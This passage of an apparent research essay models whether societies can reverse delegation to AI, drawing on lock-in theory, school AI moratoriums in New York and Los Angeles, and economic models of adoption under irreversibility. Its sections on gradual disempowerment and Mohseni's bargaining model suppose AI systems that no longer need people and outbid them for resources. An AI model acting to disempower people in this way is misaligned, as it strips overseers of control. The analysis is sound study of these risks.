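In a whole population, Hila expects unchecked errors to spread while people lose the ability to notice them. Careful users get drawn in as well, because they fall behind once most others have adopted the faster method. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash, the value of delegating when n people delegate is

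U(n) = Q(n)/E + jn

where Q is the quality of the results, E the effort they take, and j the gain from working the same way as each additional person. Suppose quality falls as n rises. Delegating still becomes more attractive as long as the fall in Q/E from one more user is smaller than j, so people can have a growing incentive to delegate while the work gets worse. Hila calls the result sociotechnical lock-in. The formula gives only the value of delegating, however, and a modeller would need a matching one for careful work to show that people would stay.

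Hila describes two ways out. One is for small groups, such as a start-up, where people can openly discuss how they should use AI and so make commitments they feel bound by. Merely observing each other doesn't create such commitments. It can even speed up delegation, since people see colleagues getting ahead with AI, and some who use it may deny it to save face.

In larger groups, institutions have to change the payoffs through audits, penalties, and rules on disclosing AI use. In the example, checking becomes the better choice if the expected penalty for not checking exceeds $1 million, so if audits catch one offender in four, the fine must exceed $4 million. Hila does not expect such rules to eliminate free-riding.

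Two insurers that compete year after year might not need a regulator. If each would stop checking for good once the other did, the first to stop would gain $1 million once and then lose $1 million every year, a loss with a present value of $20 million at a 5% discount rate. But each has to see whether the other is checking, and that gets harder as the number of firms grows.

How long a remedy must last depends on which model applies. In the R(s) model, the government can stop paying once half the industry has gone back. In a prisoner's dilemma, firms resume their old behaviour as soon as enforcement ends. A regulator could ask whether a firm would return if all its rivals already had. If so, a temporary push may be enough, but if the firm would still delegate, only a lasting rule will work. Hila presents no data on which situation is more common. The responsible players in Hila's dilemma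 still use AI, so players can escape it by checking more, without returning.

### Arthur and the dispute over lock-in

Hila builds on Arthur (1989). *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* showed how chance can decide which technology wins. Two technologies compete for adopters who arrive in random order, and each becomes more valuable as more people use it. Suppose half of the newcomers naturally prefer technology A by 10 points, half prefer B by 10, and each existing user adds one point to a technology's value. Once A is more than 10 users ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and B never gains another user. Early luck can therefore lead the market to settle on a technology that is worse in the long run.

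Arthur's model explains why newcomers join the majority. But it assumes that adopters choose a technology once and keep it, so it cannot show that existing users would be unable to leave together.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis challenged the standard example of harmful lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, which had supposedly kept typists from adopting the faster Dvorak layout. They argued that the tests favouring Dvorak were poorly controlled and that some had links to its inventor, while a US government experiment in 1956 found no benefit from retraining typists. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they distinguished choices that people regret only in hindsight from choices that they could have improved on at the time for less than the improvement was worth. They argued that proven cases of the second kind are rare, partly because anyone who could organise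 a worthwhile switch would profit from doing so.

The R(s) model illustrates both sides of this dispute. If all 1,000 insurers use AI, a full return costs $3 billion and saves $3 billion. Nobody goes back, but the industry loses nothing by staying. A subsidy would bring firms back but produce no net gain. At s = 0.9, a return would save $180 million, so Liebowitz and Margolis would ask why nobody has organised it and charged a fee.

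Several obstacles might prevent anyone from organising a return by everyone. The organiser would need to sign up hundreds of rivals, and competition law might forbid the agreement. An insurer that pays to train adjusters cannot stop others from hiring them. The maker of a better keyboard can offer low prices to win its first users and recover the money later, but nobody owns a profession's skills in that way. The record on keyboards is therefore a stronger reason to demand evidence of harmful lock-in to AI than to expect markets to undo it.

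### School districts that restricted AI

Public authorities can sometimes impose a change that nobody would make alone. A student who gives up AI while classmates keep using it may do more work and get lower marks. A district can restrict AI for all students at once, and on 2 September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced such restrictions.

New York City's moratorium bars student-facing generative AI for one school year in classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade. It affects nearly 600,000 students, about two thirds of the total (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). High-school students can use generative AI only in certain settings, including career courses and five pilots with room for at most 50,000 students. There are exceptions for students with disabilities and those learning English. Teachers may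 plan lessons with AI but may not grade with it (Samuels, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*).

Los Angeles restricted students of all ages from using AI tools, but only on devices that the district owns. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, puts the number of students at an estimated 378,000. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that senior administrators introduced the rule without a vote of the school board, whose members were surprised to learn of it. Before the moratorium, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after some training, according to K-12 Dive's *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (2026). The moratorium therefore took away little that the district had officially allowed younger children to use.

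The districts enforce their rules differently. Los Angeles relies mainly on software that blocks AI tools on students' laptops and tablets (LAist, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, 2026). It has no policy yet for students' own devices, though it can track what they do while logged in to a district account. New York said it would drop 38 programs or disable their AI features (Gould, *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*, 2026). Samuels acknowledged that schools might have other AI tools, since companies add AI to existing software through updates. The city trusts its staff to comply when it comes to those tools. Students who cheat with AI face the same penalties as for plagiarism, up to suspension, but teachers say such cheating is widespread and hard to prove.

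A complete block on AI may be impossible. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) notes that Google Search now summarises results with AI by default and that common presentation tools include AI features. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the search summaries, but they can hardly avoid reading them.

Early reports contain almost no evidence on how much students use AI under the new rules. In October, *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms* (Gould, 2026) described students' complaints about staff who used AI for slideshows, quizzes and a poster of a school mascot. Most of this appears to be within the rules, and the complaints don't cover students' own use. The article also cites a February Pew survey in which a majority of American teenagers used chatbots for help with school. The survey was national and predates the restrictions, so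 it can't show whether students' use has changed under them.

Both districts had already tried a narrower restriction. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. By May 2023 New York's then chancellor was ready to embrace ChatGPT, and by August Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if the districts relax the rules again, because parents and teachers campaigned for the current ones. These restrictions show that an authority can act for everyone at once, but they are temporary, so they don't show that it can make the change last.

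Unlike the insurers in the R(s) model, the school districts did not need to recruit thousands of people who remembered how to work without AI, because their teachers had never left. The restrictions are therefore a test of collective action when R is fairly low, and they offer little guidance for an industry whose experts have gone.

### Banning AI does not restore practice

A return means that people do the work themselves again, which a ban on AI does not guarantee. A student whose school laptop blocks chatbots can still have one write an essay on a phone at home. A teacher who suspects this may stop setting essays, and the student then uses less AI but gets no more practice. A school that has students write by hand in class restores practice even if it bans nothing.

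The skill models do not capture this difference because they have only two activities. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, a learner practises every task they do not delegate, so a ban automatically rebuilds skill. In Lambiotte's population, everyone who stops using AI immediately starts relearning. To model a ban, a researcher needs separate variables for how much people delegate and how much they practise.

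For example, suppose a student writes three essays a week with AI, one in class and two at home. If the ban works only at school, one of the three becomes practice. If the teacher then moves one home essay into class, two of the three do, although the ban has not changed. More practice in class takes lesson time and teachers' attention, which belong in R, while blocking software costs much less. A district that counts only the cost of the ban could therefore underestimate the cost of a return.

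The same gap could be dangerous in insurance. If a law banned AI systems from deciding claims starting next Monday, an insurer without adjusters would comply by leaving claims unpaid. Lawmakers would need to give insurers time to train adjusters before the ban took effect, and perhaps fund the training.

As with the claims adjusters, finding out whether students have regained any skills would take tests of unaided work and a comparison group. That group could be similar districts that still allow AI. Counting blocked programs or logins would not be enough. New York has asked a coalition of students, parents, educators and outside experts to assess its moratorium and make recommendations, which are due in April 2027.

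## Adding return to a model of human disempowerment

The school districts in New York and Los Angeles have restricted AI, relaxed their rules and restricted it again. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, societies will eventually lose the ability to reverse course in this way. A three-state model can show how much that conclusion depends on the cost of switching back.

### Three states and three rates

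The model follows one domain of decisions, such as how a country's insurers settle claims. The domain is always in one of three states: human-run, delegated or locked in. People delegate a human-run domain at an annual rate u. A delegated domain returns to human control at annual rate v and becomes locked in at annual rate w. A rate of 0.5 means the change would take two years on average if no other change were possible.

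The locked-in state is absorbing, which fits the strict test for permanent disempowerment in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*.

Let H be the average time to lock-in for a human-run domain, and D the average time for a delegated one. Then

H = 1/u + D

D = 1/(v + w) + [v/(v + w)]H

The first equation adds the wait before delegation. In the second, the delegated period lasts 1/(v + w) years on average, and with probability v/(v + w) it ends in a return, which starts the process again. Solving the two equations gives

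H = 1/u + (u + v)/(uw)

With u = 0.5 and w = 0.02, people delegate after two years on average, and a delegated domain has roughly a 2% chance each year of becoming locked in.

| Return rate (v) | Average time to lock-in | Locked in within 50 years | Locked in within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 years | 62% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 102 years | 38% | 62% |
| 2 | 252 years | 18% | 33% |

Return delays lock-in but does not prevent it as long as w stays above zero. In every row, the domain spends an average of 50 years (1/w) in the delegated state before it locks in. Returns only spread those years out, with periods of human control in between.

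The delay may be small if firms return only when it pays them to. In the earlier investment model, where R helps to set the return threshold, an insurer that had just delegated had a 50% chance of returning within about seven years at the lower switching cost and 32 years at the higher one. Return rates of 0.1 and 0.022 per year give the same chances. At these rates, the average time to lock-in is 62 and 54 years respectively, compared with 52 if nobody ever returns. With a moderate R, the possibility of return therefore delays lock-in by an average of two to ten years.

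The speed of return matters much more if R rises during each period of delegation. Suppose lock-in is impossible for the first four years of a period and certain after that, because the last trained adjuster leaves. The average time to lock-in is then 6 years with no returns, 28 years at v = 0.5 and about 7,450 years at v = 2, because at v = 2 hardly any period lasts four years.

The claim that return only delays lock-in also depends on a strict definition of lock-in. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses a looser one. It calls a change practically irreversible if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it by the time it has happened. A change could meet this definition in 2060, and people could still undo it a century later. Under this definition, return changes the long-run outcome. If people escape from lock-in once a century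 on average, the domain spends 66% of the long run locked in when v = 0, 50% when v = 0.5 and 28% when v = 2.

### Returns that teach something

A return that restores the original conditions also restores the risk of lock-in. At v = 0.5, each period of delegation has a 3.8% chance of ending in lock-in, so people who keep taking that chance will eventually be locked in. A return changes this long-run outcome only if it changes what people do afterwards.

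Suppose each return halves w, perhaps because people who have just struggled to take the work back decide to keep some staff trained and the records readable. The risk is then 3.8% in the first period of delegation, 2.0% in the second, 1.0% in the third, and so on. The chance of escaping lock-in every time is

1/(1.04 × 1.02 × 1.01 × …) = 0.92

so eventual lock-in falls from certain to about 8%. The lessons do not have to be so large. If each return cuts w by only a tenth, the chance of eventual lock-in is about 33%.

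People could also learn to delegate less. Suppose w never changes, but after each return there is a one-in-ten chance that people permanently stop delegating the domain, for example by passing a lasting law. The chance of eventual lock-in is then 29%.

R still matters because people can learn from a return only if they make one before lock-in. If each return halves w, the chance of eventual lock-in is about 31% at a return rate of 0.1 and about 75% at 0.022. A high R is therefore more harmful here than in the model without learning, where it made a difference of only a few years.

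People might draw the wrong lesson from a painful return and decide never to try again. If each return halves v instead of w, the average time to lock-in falls from 102 years to about 60.

### When failures have a common cause

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) gives a reason to expect w to rise as people delegate more. If each of N AI actions has a small, independent chance p of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such contribution is

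1 − (1 − p)^N

With a million actions a year and a chance of one in 50 million for each, this comes to 2% a year. With ten million actions, it is 18%. A society could make each action safer and still face a higher w if it delegated many more actions.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful if many organisations use the same few models. Suppose five domains each have a 2% annual chance of lock-in. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one domain locks in each year is about 10%, but there is almost no chance that all five do, so people in the remaining domains can learn from the failure. If a single flaw would lock in all five together, the annual chance of any lock-in is only 2%, but no domain would be left where people could apply what they learned.

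Shared causes also limit what people can learn from their own returns. An insurance industry that keeps its adjusters in practice is less exposed to its own mistakes, but it may be just as exposed to a power grid failure or a change in who controls the government. If a tenth of the original w comes from causes like these, which returns cannot reduce, lock-in is certain again, after about 930 years on average. If half does, the average is about 194 years. The 8% figure is therefore a best case, because it assumes that people keep learning from returns and that what they learn applies to every route to lock-in.

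### Where Sahoo's model rules out recovery

The same questions apply to published models. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo argues that AI systems built to hold attention will push governments towards visible crises and away from slow, serious problems. Officials then delegate more because human deliberation looks too slow, and they lose the expertise needed to challenge AI. The values already built into the systems become hard to change because nobody can contest them.

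Sahoo represents the loss of expertise with an equation for C, the capacity of human institutions to contest and change AI decisions. With the symbols simplified and the baseline values filled in, it is

C(next year) = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09q)

D is the share of decisions delegated to AI, and q is 1 in years when people leave their capacity unused and 0 otherwise. D rises as AI amplifies crises and as C falls. If people delegate everything and never use their capacity, they keep 83% of it each year, and about 3% is left after 18 years.

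Sahoo reports that institutions pass the point of no return after about 18 years. Formal channels for contesting AI decisions, or minimum levels of attention for high-impact problems, delay this to about 25 years. Protected budgets for long-term institutions delay it to about 38 years. Sahoo concludes that the usual remedies delay the point of no return but do not prevent institutions from reaching it.

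That conclusion follows from the equation. The bracket is never greater than 1, so capacity, C, can stay level or fall but never rise. Even if people took back every decision and practised for fifty years, C would stay where it was. If they kept delegating a fixed share of decisions, however small, C would fall to zero from any starting point. The point of no return is a level of C that this decline passes through, and the equation is the same above and below it.

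Sahoo's sensitivity analysis does not test this assumption because every run leaves out recovery. Varying the two loss rates moves the point of no return from between 8 and 12 years to between 40 and 50. Sahoo treats the unchanged endpoint as a sign of robustness, but without recovery every run has to end in the same place. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under a full package of reforms, which the published equation cannot produce.

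The loss rates come from studies of outsourcing, privatisation and disuse. These rates may show how fast institutions lose capacity, but they do not show whether institutions could rebuild it. The other evidence is that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover after the financial crisis. This shows that governments can fail to restore a budget for many years, but not that they tried to rebuild expertise and could not.

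Suppose people regain capacity (C) through the decisions they still make, at a rate of 0.2 a year. This adds the term 0.2(1 − D)(1 − C) to the equation, where D is the share of decisions delegated. If people delegate 80% of decisions, C settles at 38% of its full level. If they delegate half, it settles at 71%. Because D rises as C falls, total collapse could still be stable, but so could a state in which people keep most of their capacity. Sahoo says that the original model is bistable in this way, but that would require delegation to stop completely at high capacity, which the paper does not specify.

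*Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) starts from an equation that allows recovery. Human capacity grows with the work people still do, shrinks with the work they hand over, and gets a further boost, r, from outside measures such as education. That one term keeps the capacity of people who hand over everything from falling to zero. It settles at r/b instead, where b is the rate of decay. The equation is flawed at the other extreme, though, because the capacity of people who hand over nothing grows without limit.

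### Whether the ability to return preserves bargaining power

Losing capacity may matter less if AI systems still need people, since people could then bargain for good treatment. Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that this protection fades as AI becomes more capable. In the model, people and AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources. The split depends on each side's bargaining power and its fallback (what it would have if bargaining failed).

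People need some share h of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, h is 20%. An AI system that cares nothing for people will leave them that much only if they have enough leverage. Let n be the fraction of its output that it would lose without human cooperation, and c the further cost that people could impose on it, as a fraction of its maximum output. The condition is

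h < n + c

Suppose n is 15% and c is 10%. Their sum, 25%, exceeds 20%, so an agreement that leaves people better off than before is possible, provided that 25% is also enough to keep them working for the AI system. If n falls to 5%, the sum is only 15% and such an agreement is no longer possible. A threat to do a fixed amount of damage also weakens as AI output grows, because c is a fraction of that output.

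The ability to return affects what people can fall back on if bargaining with AI fails. Let d be the fraction of their pre-AI welfare that they would lose in that case. d might be close to 1 if they could never do the work themselves again, but 0.1 if they could take it back at a moderate R. People will not accept an agreement that leaves them worse off than their fallback, so a credible ability to return sets a minimum level for their welfare.

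The table applies Mohseni's formulas to an AI system that does not care about people. The figures show human welfare as a percentage of its pre-AI level. In the first two columns of results, the system would produce half as much without people, and it must leave them at least 5% of resources to keep their cooperation. In the last column, it does not need people, and they cannot hurt it.

| Loss if bargaining fails (d) | Equal bargaining power | AI has 90% of bargaining power | AI does not need people |
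|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127% | 108% | 100% |
| 10% | 124% | 100% | 90% |
| Everything | 96% | 35% | 0% |

The ability to return is worth most to people when they are otherwise weakest. With equal bargaining power, reducing d from 1 to 0.1 raises their welfare from 96% to 124% of its earlier level. When AI does not need them, the same reduction raises it from zero to 90%. However, the ability to return does not guarantee people a share of the gains from AI. The floor it sets can never exceed 100% of their earlier welfare, since people who go back to doing everything themselves do not get the benefits of AI.

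Mohseni considers the related objection that an AI system that does not need people might leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that people would then keep their pre-AI welfare, but replies that AI could outbid them for land, energy and materials even without conflict. This seriously limits what R can measure. An insurer might keep a full staff of trained adjusters and still be unable to pay for their offices and electricity. To keep d low, people need the skills to live and work without AI and control of enough resources to do so.

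The floor also differs from leverage over AI. Mohseni shows that if an AI system can get the same help from several groups of people, each group gets only its fallback, however much the system depends on that help. The ability to return protects a group, but it does not force the AI system to offer more, because the system can get the same help from another group. The groups would have to act together to turn their ability to return into a share of the gains.

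In a two-period version of the model, people can stop AI from becoming more capable and independent before they lose the power to do so. They stop it if they expect the later agreement to be worse for them than the present one, even when both sides could gain from continuing. A reliable way back makes the later agreement less threatening, so it can remove some of the need to stop. But it won't be enough if people are doing well today. If their welfare is 120% of its pre-AI level, a promise that it will never fall below 90% still leaves them with much to lose.

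Mohseni assumes, without deriving it, that d rises as AI becomes more capable. If people could keep d low, the model would still imply that they need AI to care about them in order to gain from it, but the risk that they end up far worse off than before AI would be much smaller.

### What a finite reversal cost would change elsewhere

Sahoo's equation rules out recovery because capacity never grows. Other models rule it out in the equation for delegation. In *The enrichment paradox*, people change how much they delegate, D, at a rate proportional to D(1 − D). Once they delegate everything, that rate is zero, so they never cut back, whatever happens to their skills or to AI.

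Social pressure can prevent a return well before that point. With the paper's baseline values and an AI capability of 0.9, even a fully skilled population would keep delegating more if it already delegated over 10% of its tasks. In this model, restoring everyone's skill would not be enough to reverse delegation, because people would also have to stop following each other.

The table compares these models with those from earlier sections.

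| Model | When people take work back | What makes delegation last | What a finite R changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and Singh | Whenever they are cheaper | AI stays cheaper by assumption | Nothing while AI is cheaper |
| Moon and Boudreaux | When a decisive coalition chooses to | One coalition decides everything | Nothing unless people can form a decisive coalition |
| Sahoo | No rule | Capacity never rises | Capacity can recover, so collapse is no longer inevitable |
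| Mohseni | When bargaining fails | AI stops needing people | Puts a floor under human welfare |
| Huang and Vishnoi | When they do better than AI | Lost skill and reliance reinforce each other | R is already finite, and cheaper practice would help only people who try it |
| Lambiotte | When they copy someone who works without AI | People copy what pays today | R is already finite, and faster relearning makes a return more likely |
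| Frigerio and colleagues | When they copy others or switch spontaneously | The same, but more weakly when people keep their own skills | Much the same as in Lambiotte's model |
| *The enrichment paradox* | When their skill outweighs AI's capability and social pressure | Delegation feeds on itself and stops changing at 100% | Little, unless outages or rules make people practise |

Making R finite would overturn the conclusion of only Sahoo's model. In the other models, delegation lasts because of prices, authority, bargaining or imitation, and a lower R helps only if those factors allow people to reverse the delegation.

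A modeller can find which assumption prevents return with a simple experiment. The modeller runs the model until people delegate almost everything, forces delegation down to 1% for several decades, then lets it move freely again. In Sahoo's model, capacity keeps falling slowly throughout, so the capacity equation is what prevents return. In Lambiotte's, skills recover, and people keep working without AI as long as AI earns less than an expert does. If skills recover but people delegate everything again as soon as they can, the cause must be how the model assumes they choose.

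### If AI keeps improving

An obvious objection to the three-state model is that v will fall as AI gets better, because people will have fewer reasons to take work back and will find it harder to compete when they do. Suppose v starts at 0.5 and shrinks by about 5% a year. Even with no risk of lock-in, people who delegate a domain in year 50 have only a 56% chance of ever taking it back. For a domain delegated in year 100, the chance is about 6%, so delegation becomes nearly permanent without a lock-in event.

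Whether this is disempowerment depends on why v falls. The return rate combines how often people want the work back with how likely they are to succeed when they try. A fall in either would look the same in a record of how often people return, so a model should represent them separately.

Harm from AI can also raise v again. New York and Los Angeles imposed their latest restrictions when AI was far more capable than it had been in 2023, partly because parents and teachers campaigned for them. Greater use of AI could produce more incidents that make people want to return, even if each system is safer. Harm can have this effect only if people notice it. The learner in Huang and Vishnoi's model never produces worse work than at the start, and so gets no signal to go back.

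More frequent harms are also not reassuring in themselves, because some of them may cause lock-in. If ten times as much AI activity raises both v and w tenfold, to 5 and 0.2, each period of delegation still has a 3.8% chance of ending in lock-in. But the periods are much shorter and start more often, so the average time to lock-in falls from 102 years to 57. If each return halves w, the chance of eventual lock-in stays at about 8%. The ratio of w to v therefore matters more than either rate alone, and more frequent harms improve the odds only if they increase the rate of return by a larger factor than the rate of lock-in.

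## Choosing when to intervene

People can respond to harm from AI only once they notice it, and by then switching back may have become more expensive. A regulator who acts early may forbid something harmless. But if the regulator waits for proof before ordering insurers to return to human adjusters, there may be no adjusters left to hire.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the need is obvious, "change has become expensive, difficult, and time-consuming". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that this knowledge comes late because young technologies are still changing and their effects become evident only as people deploy them widely and organise social and economic life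 around them.

Collingridge recommended favoring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply, do little damage in the meantime, and cost little to fix. An insurer could follow this advice by having people recheck a sample of the AI system's decisions every month, delegating small claims first, and keeping some adjusters in practice. A model needs separate variables for the time it takes to detect harm, the annual loss until then, and R, because reducing R achieves little if the harm goes undetected for ten years.

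Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage deeply with Collingridge's work. The dilemma is also less strict than it sounds. Early ignorance is rarely complete, because developers can test a system before releasing it, and they can change its design during development without waiting for a government to intervene. R also does not always keep rising, and once it levels off, waiting for better evidence no longer raises the cost of a return.

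Correctability also costs money. An insurer that delegates only small claims gives up the savings on large ones, and it pays salaries to the adjusters whose skills it maintains.

### Quasi-option value

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied projects that destroy something irreplaceable, such as building on a wilderness. They showed that a planner who judges these projects by today's expected costs and benefits will approve too many of them, because the comparison leaves out the value of keeping the choice open while the planner learns more. This is called the quasi-option value. It follows the same logic as a firm's option value but counts costs and benefits to everyone, and it exists even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

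Suppose a regulator is deciding whether a country's insurers may let AI decide claims. There are two periods, and money in the second counts for 90% as much as money in the first. AI brings $1 billion in benefits per period, but there is a 30% chance it also does $3 billion of harm per period. The expected gain is therefore $0.1 billion per period. The regulator will learn from studies before the second period whether AI is harmful. Insurers that have delegated can never go back.

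| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Approve AI now | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = $0.19bn |
| Wait, then approve without looking at the studies | 0.9 × 0.1 = $0.09bn |
| Wait, then approve only if the studies find AI safe | 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = $0.63bn |

A regulator who didn't account for the studies would compare the first two rows and approve AI now. The quasi-option value is the difference between the last two rows, $0.54 billion, and including it reverses the decision.

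If insurers could switch back for free, approving AI now would be worth $0.73 billion, more than waiting. If switching back would cost the industry R, approving now is better only if R is below about $0.37 billion. That limit is low because waiting gives up only $0.1 billion of expected gain.

This reasoning assumes that the studies will become available whether or not anyone uses AI. Two economic models of AI adoption differ on that assumption and lead to nearly opposite recommendations for regulators.

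### Why Acemoglu and Lensman favour slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one such as AI. The new technology improves faster, but a "disaster" may reveal that it has many harmful uses. Let p be the probability that a disaster is coming at all, and λ the annual rate at which it arrives if so. Each quiet year is good news, so p falls:

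dp/dt = −λp(1 − p)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, p starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year. After 20 quiet years p is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%. The speed of learning doesn't depend on how many sectors use AI. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

When a disaster arrives, each sector using AI has a probability η of being unable to switch back. The other sectors switch back immediately and for free. The cost of switching back, R, is therefore infinite with probability η and zero otherwise.

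Let O be a sector's annual output with the old technology and N its output with AI. These grow at rates g₀ and g₁, and the discount rate is r. After a disaster, a sector that still uses AI does annual harm of h times N, where h is at least 1. If AI suits all sectors equally well, a sector should use it when

N − O > pλη[O/(r − g₀) + (h − 1)N/(r − g₁)]

The left side is this year's gain from using AI. On the right, pλ is the annual chance of a disaster, η is the chance of being unable to leave, and the bracket is the loss from staying forever. This loss is the old technology's output, which the sector gives up, plus the amount by which harm exceeds AI's output.

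If η is zero, the right side is also zero, so every sector should use AI as soon as it is slightly better than the old technology, however harmful a disaster would be. The table applies the condition to their example, in which r is 4% and h ranges from 1 to 5. The two technologies start equally good, but the old one improves by 2% a year and AI by 2.6%.

| Chance that a sector cannot switch back (η) | Least harmful sectors adopt after | Most harmful sectors adopt after |
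|---|---|---|
| 0 | no delay | no delay |
| 1% | 10 months | 5 years |
| 10% | 6 years | 22 years |
| 50% (their value) | 18 years | 43 years |
| 100% | 25 years | 53 years |

Even a 1% chance that return is impossible causes years of delay, because the loss from staying for ever is initially worth about 336 years of output in the most harmful sectors. A 1% chance of that loss is equivalent to a certain reversal cost of more than three years' output. If every sector could instead return for one year's output, they would all adopt within about 19 months. The decades of delay therefore come from the possibility that return is impossible, and a merely expensive return would not justify them.

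The model probably understates the case for caution in one respect, because it assumes that everyone recognises the disaster the moment it happens and that sectors that can return do so immediately. The insurer, however, would need years to notice the harm and rebuild its team, and the harm would continue in the meantime.

Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once language models are in use in secondary education, it may be impossible to roll them back, even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Schools can roll back some uses more easily than others, as the restrictions in New York and Los Angeles show, so a modeller would do better to estimate η for each use of AI than for education as a whole.

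Faster progress in AI makes the best adoption path slower in the long run. If AI improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, the most harmful sectors should wait about 59 years instead of 43. Harm grows with AI's capability, and when most of AI's benefits lie far in the future, a delay of a few years forgoes relatively little of them. In the earlier investment model, by contrast, expected improvement led a firm to delegate slightly sooner, because that model didn't include social harm that grows with capability.

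Firms that bear only part of the harm will adopt too early. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax on the use of AI that is proportional to η. In a sector where a disaster would cause harm equal to three times output, and firms would bear a third of that harm, the values above give an initial tax of 71% of output if η is 50%, but only 14% if η is 10%. Such a tax would give firms a reason to remain able to stop using AI, provided they could prove to the tax authority that they were able to.

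### When only use reveals harm

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, makes the opposite assumption about learning, that regulators find out about harm only when people use AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first of two periods equals x, the share of possible users who have adopted it, so full adoption would reveal for certain whether AI is harmful.

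Let b be the benefit per period, d the harm, δ the discount factor and p the probability that AI is harmful. For the insurance regulator, b is $1 billion, d is $3 billion and δ is 0.9. Without learning, AI is worth using only if p is below b/d, or 0.33.

Suppose first that return is free. Full adoption is worth b − pd in the first period, and people continue in the second only if AI turns out to be safe. The total is positive when

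b − pd + δ(1 − p)b > 0

which gives

p < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb) = 1.9/3.9 ≈ 0.49

When p is between 0.33 and 0.49, the regulator should approve AI despite expecting a net loss in the first period, because the information gained is worth more than the loss. Gans's 2024 manuscript has d − δb in the denominator, which would put the cutoff at 0.90. However, the manuscript's objective function implies d + δb, and approval at p = 0.90 would lose an expected $1.6 billion.

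If return is impossible, whoever adopts in the first period has to continue in the second. When no harm appears, everyone else adopts too. The expected value is then

(x + δ)(b − pd) + δp(d − b)x(1 − x)

The second term, the value of learning, is zero at x = 0, because nobody learns anything, and at x = 1, because everybody learns the truth but nobody can act on it. It is largest when half the industry uses AI.

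With the regulator's numbers, full adoption from the start is best only while p is below 0.21. Above that, only part of the industry should adopt at first. Some adoption remains worthwhile up to p = 0.375, where the best share is 41%. (The manuscript's formula puts this cutoff at 0.42, where any adoption would lose money.) Irreversibility therefore makes an optimistic regulator more cautious, but a mildly pessimistic one should still allow a partial rollout that would not be worthwhile without learning.

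### What a finite reversal cost changes

Gans treats return as either free or impossible. To add a reversal cost, suppose that insurers which discover harm can pay R per unit of adoption to go back. They will do so if R is below d − b, the net loss from keeping a harmful system for the second period. The expected value becomes

(x + δ)(b − pd) + δp(d − b)x − δpRx²

The last term is the expected cost of going back. It contains x² because greater adoption increases both the probability of discovery and the number of insurers that have to pay.

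| Reversal cost (R) | Some adoption is worthwhile up to p = | Best share of adoption at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.487 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.437 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.402 | 72% |
| 1.5 | 0.385 | 52% |
| 2 or more | 0.375 | 41% |

Being able to return for free raises the cutoff from 0.375 to 0.487. Setting R to 1 removes about three quarters of that increase, even though insurers would still return if they discovered harm. A regulator who classified AI as reversible because firms could afford to return would therefore approve it too readily.

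The size of this effect depends on how long the harm would last. In the two-period model, a return can save at most 2 per unit of adoption, so an R of 1 offsets half of that saving. If the second period is ten times as long, the cutoff is 0.40 with no return, 0.83 with free return and 0.78 when R is 1, so the same reversal cost removes only about an eighth of the increase that free return allows. R should therefore be compared with the total loss that a return would prevent. A regulator that expects harm to continue for decades can treat even a return with a fairly high reversal cost as a real safeguard.

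### Whether tests or deployment reveal harm

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice suits harms that people can discover without using AI widely, while Gans's suits harms that appear only in use. Gans expects laboratory testing to work where test conditions resemble real ones, as they do for drugs and buildings, and to work less well where AI changes people's behaviour. For example, a short test of generative AI in education might find that it makes assessment harder and demotivates students, but could miss the new, personalised ways to learn that it might give them later.

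An AI system that handles insurance claims can cause both types of harm. The insurer can check for wrongful refusals before delegating, by testing the system on old claims with known correct outcomes. But adjusters lose their skills only after months or years of relying on AI, and colleges close their claims courses only after most of the industry has delegated. Many of the losses in the gradual disempowerment argument also appear only after delegation. This is a problem for a regulator, because the use that produces the evidence also raises R.

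A small trial avoids the problem if it is likely enough to reveal harm. Gans assumes that 10% adoption gives a 10% chance of discovering harm. If a trial covering 10% of claims were certain to reveal any harm, it would be worthwhile up to p = 0.72, even if those claims could never go back to adjusters. That is a much bigger improvement than free return provides under Gans's assumption. If harm appears mainly at scale, so that the chance of discovery is x², the cutoff without return falls from 0.375 to 0.354, and the case for learning through use mostly disappears.

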